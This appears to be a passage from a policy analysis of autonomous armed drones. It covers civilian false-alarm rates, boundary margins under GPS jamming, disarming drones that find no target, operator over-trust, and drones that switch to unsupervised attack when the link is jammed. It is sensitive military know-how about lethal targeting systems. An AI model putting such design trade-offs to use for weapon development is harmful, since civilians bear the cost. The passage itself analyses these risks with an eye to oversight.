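| Areas without civilians | False alarms on civilians and incidental harm | Harm to people who stayed or have just arrived | No warning of new arrivals |
| Refusal when uncertain | Attacks on weak evidence | Confident mistakes | Lost targets, with no operator to resolve the doubt |
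| Human confirmation | Mistakes a person can recognise | Mistakes the person shares or overlooks | No attack on anything found after the link fails |

Choosing an area with few civilian vehicles can prevent more false alarms than improving the detector. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per civilian vehicle, a drone that passes 1,000 of them will produce ten false alarms on average. If it passes only ten, the average is 0.1. This reduction requires no new training images, but it does require recent evidence that civilians have left, and some people usually stay behind after an evacuation.

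A drone can keep to a boundary only as accurately as it can estimate its position. Suppose the permitted area is a square with sides of 2 km, and jamming means the drone's position estimate could be wrong by up to 200 metres. To be certain of staying inside, the drone must keep its estimated position at least 200 metres from every edge, which leaves 64% of the area. If the error could reach 500 metres, 25% is left. A drone that can't estimate how large the error could be should end the search.

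A one-way drone that finds no acceptable target must still come down somewhere, and an armed drone that runs out of battery over a village is a danger even if its software never selected anyone. The commander needs to choose a safe place for the drone to land or crash, and the warhead should disarm before it comes down.

Human confirmation can remove many errors if the person has enough time and information. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 20 of them civilian, and an operator rejects 15 of the civilians and eight of the real targets. Of the 77 that remain, five are civilian, or 6.5%. If the operator trusts the software too much and rejects only five of the civilians, the civilian share rises to 17%. Wolf suggests giving operators information that the software hasn't used.

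Jamming affects the requirement for human approval more than the other limits, since a drone that needs approval can't attack a target it finds after losing contact. A fibre-optic cable can preserve the link, but it adds weight and restricts the drone's range. An army may therefore want software that asks for approval while it has a connection and attacks on its own when it doesn't. Human approval would then depend on whether the enemy was jamming the link. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review for weapons with both modes. Testers would also need to measure civilian false alarms with the operator disconnected.
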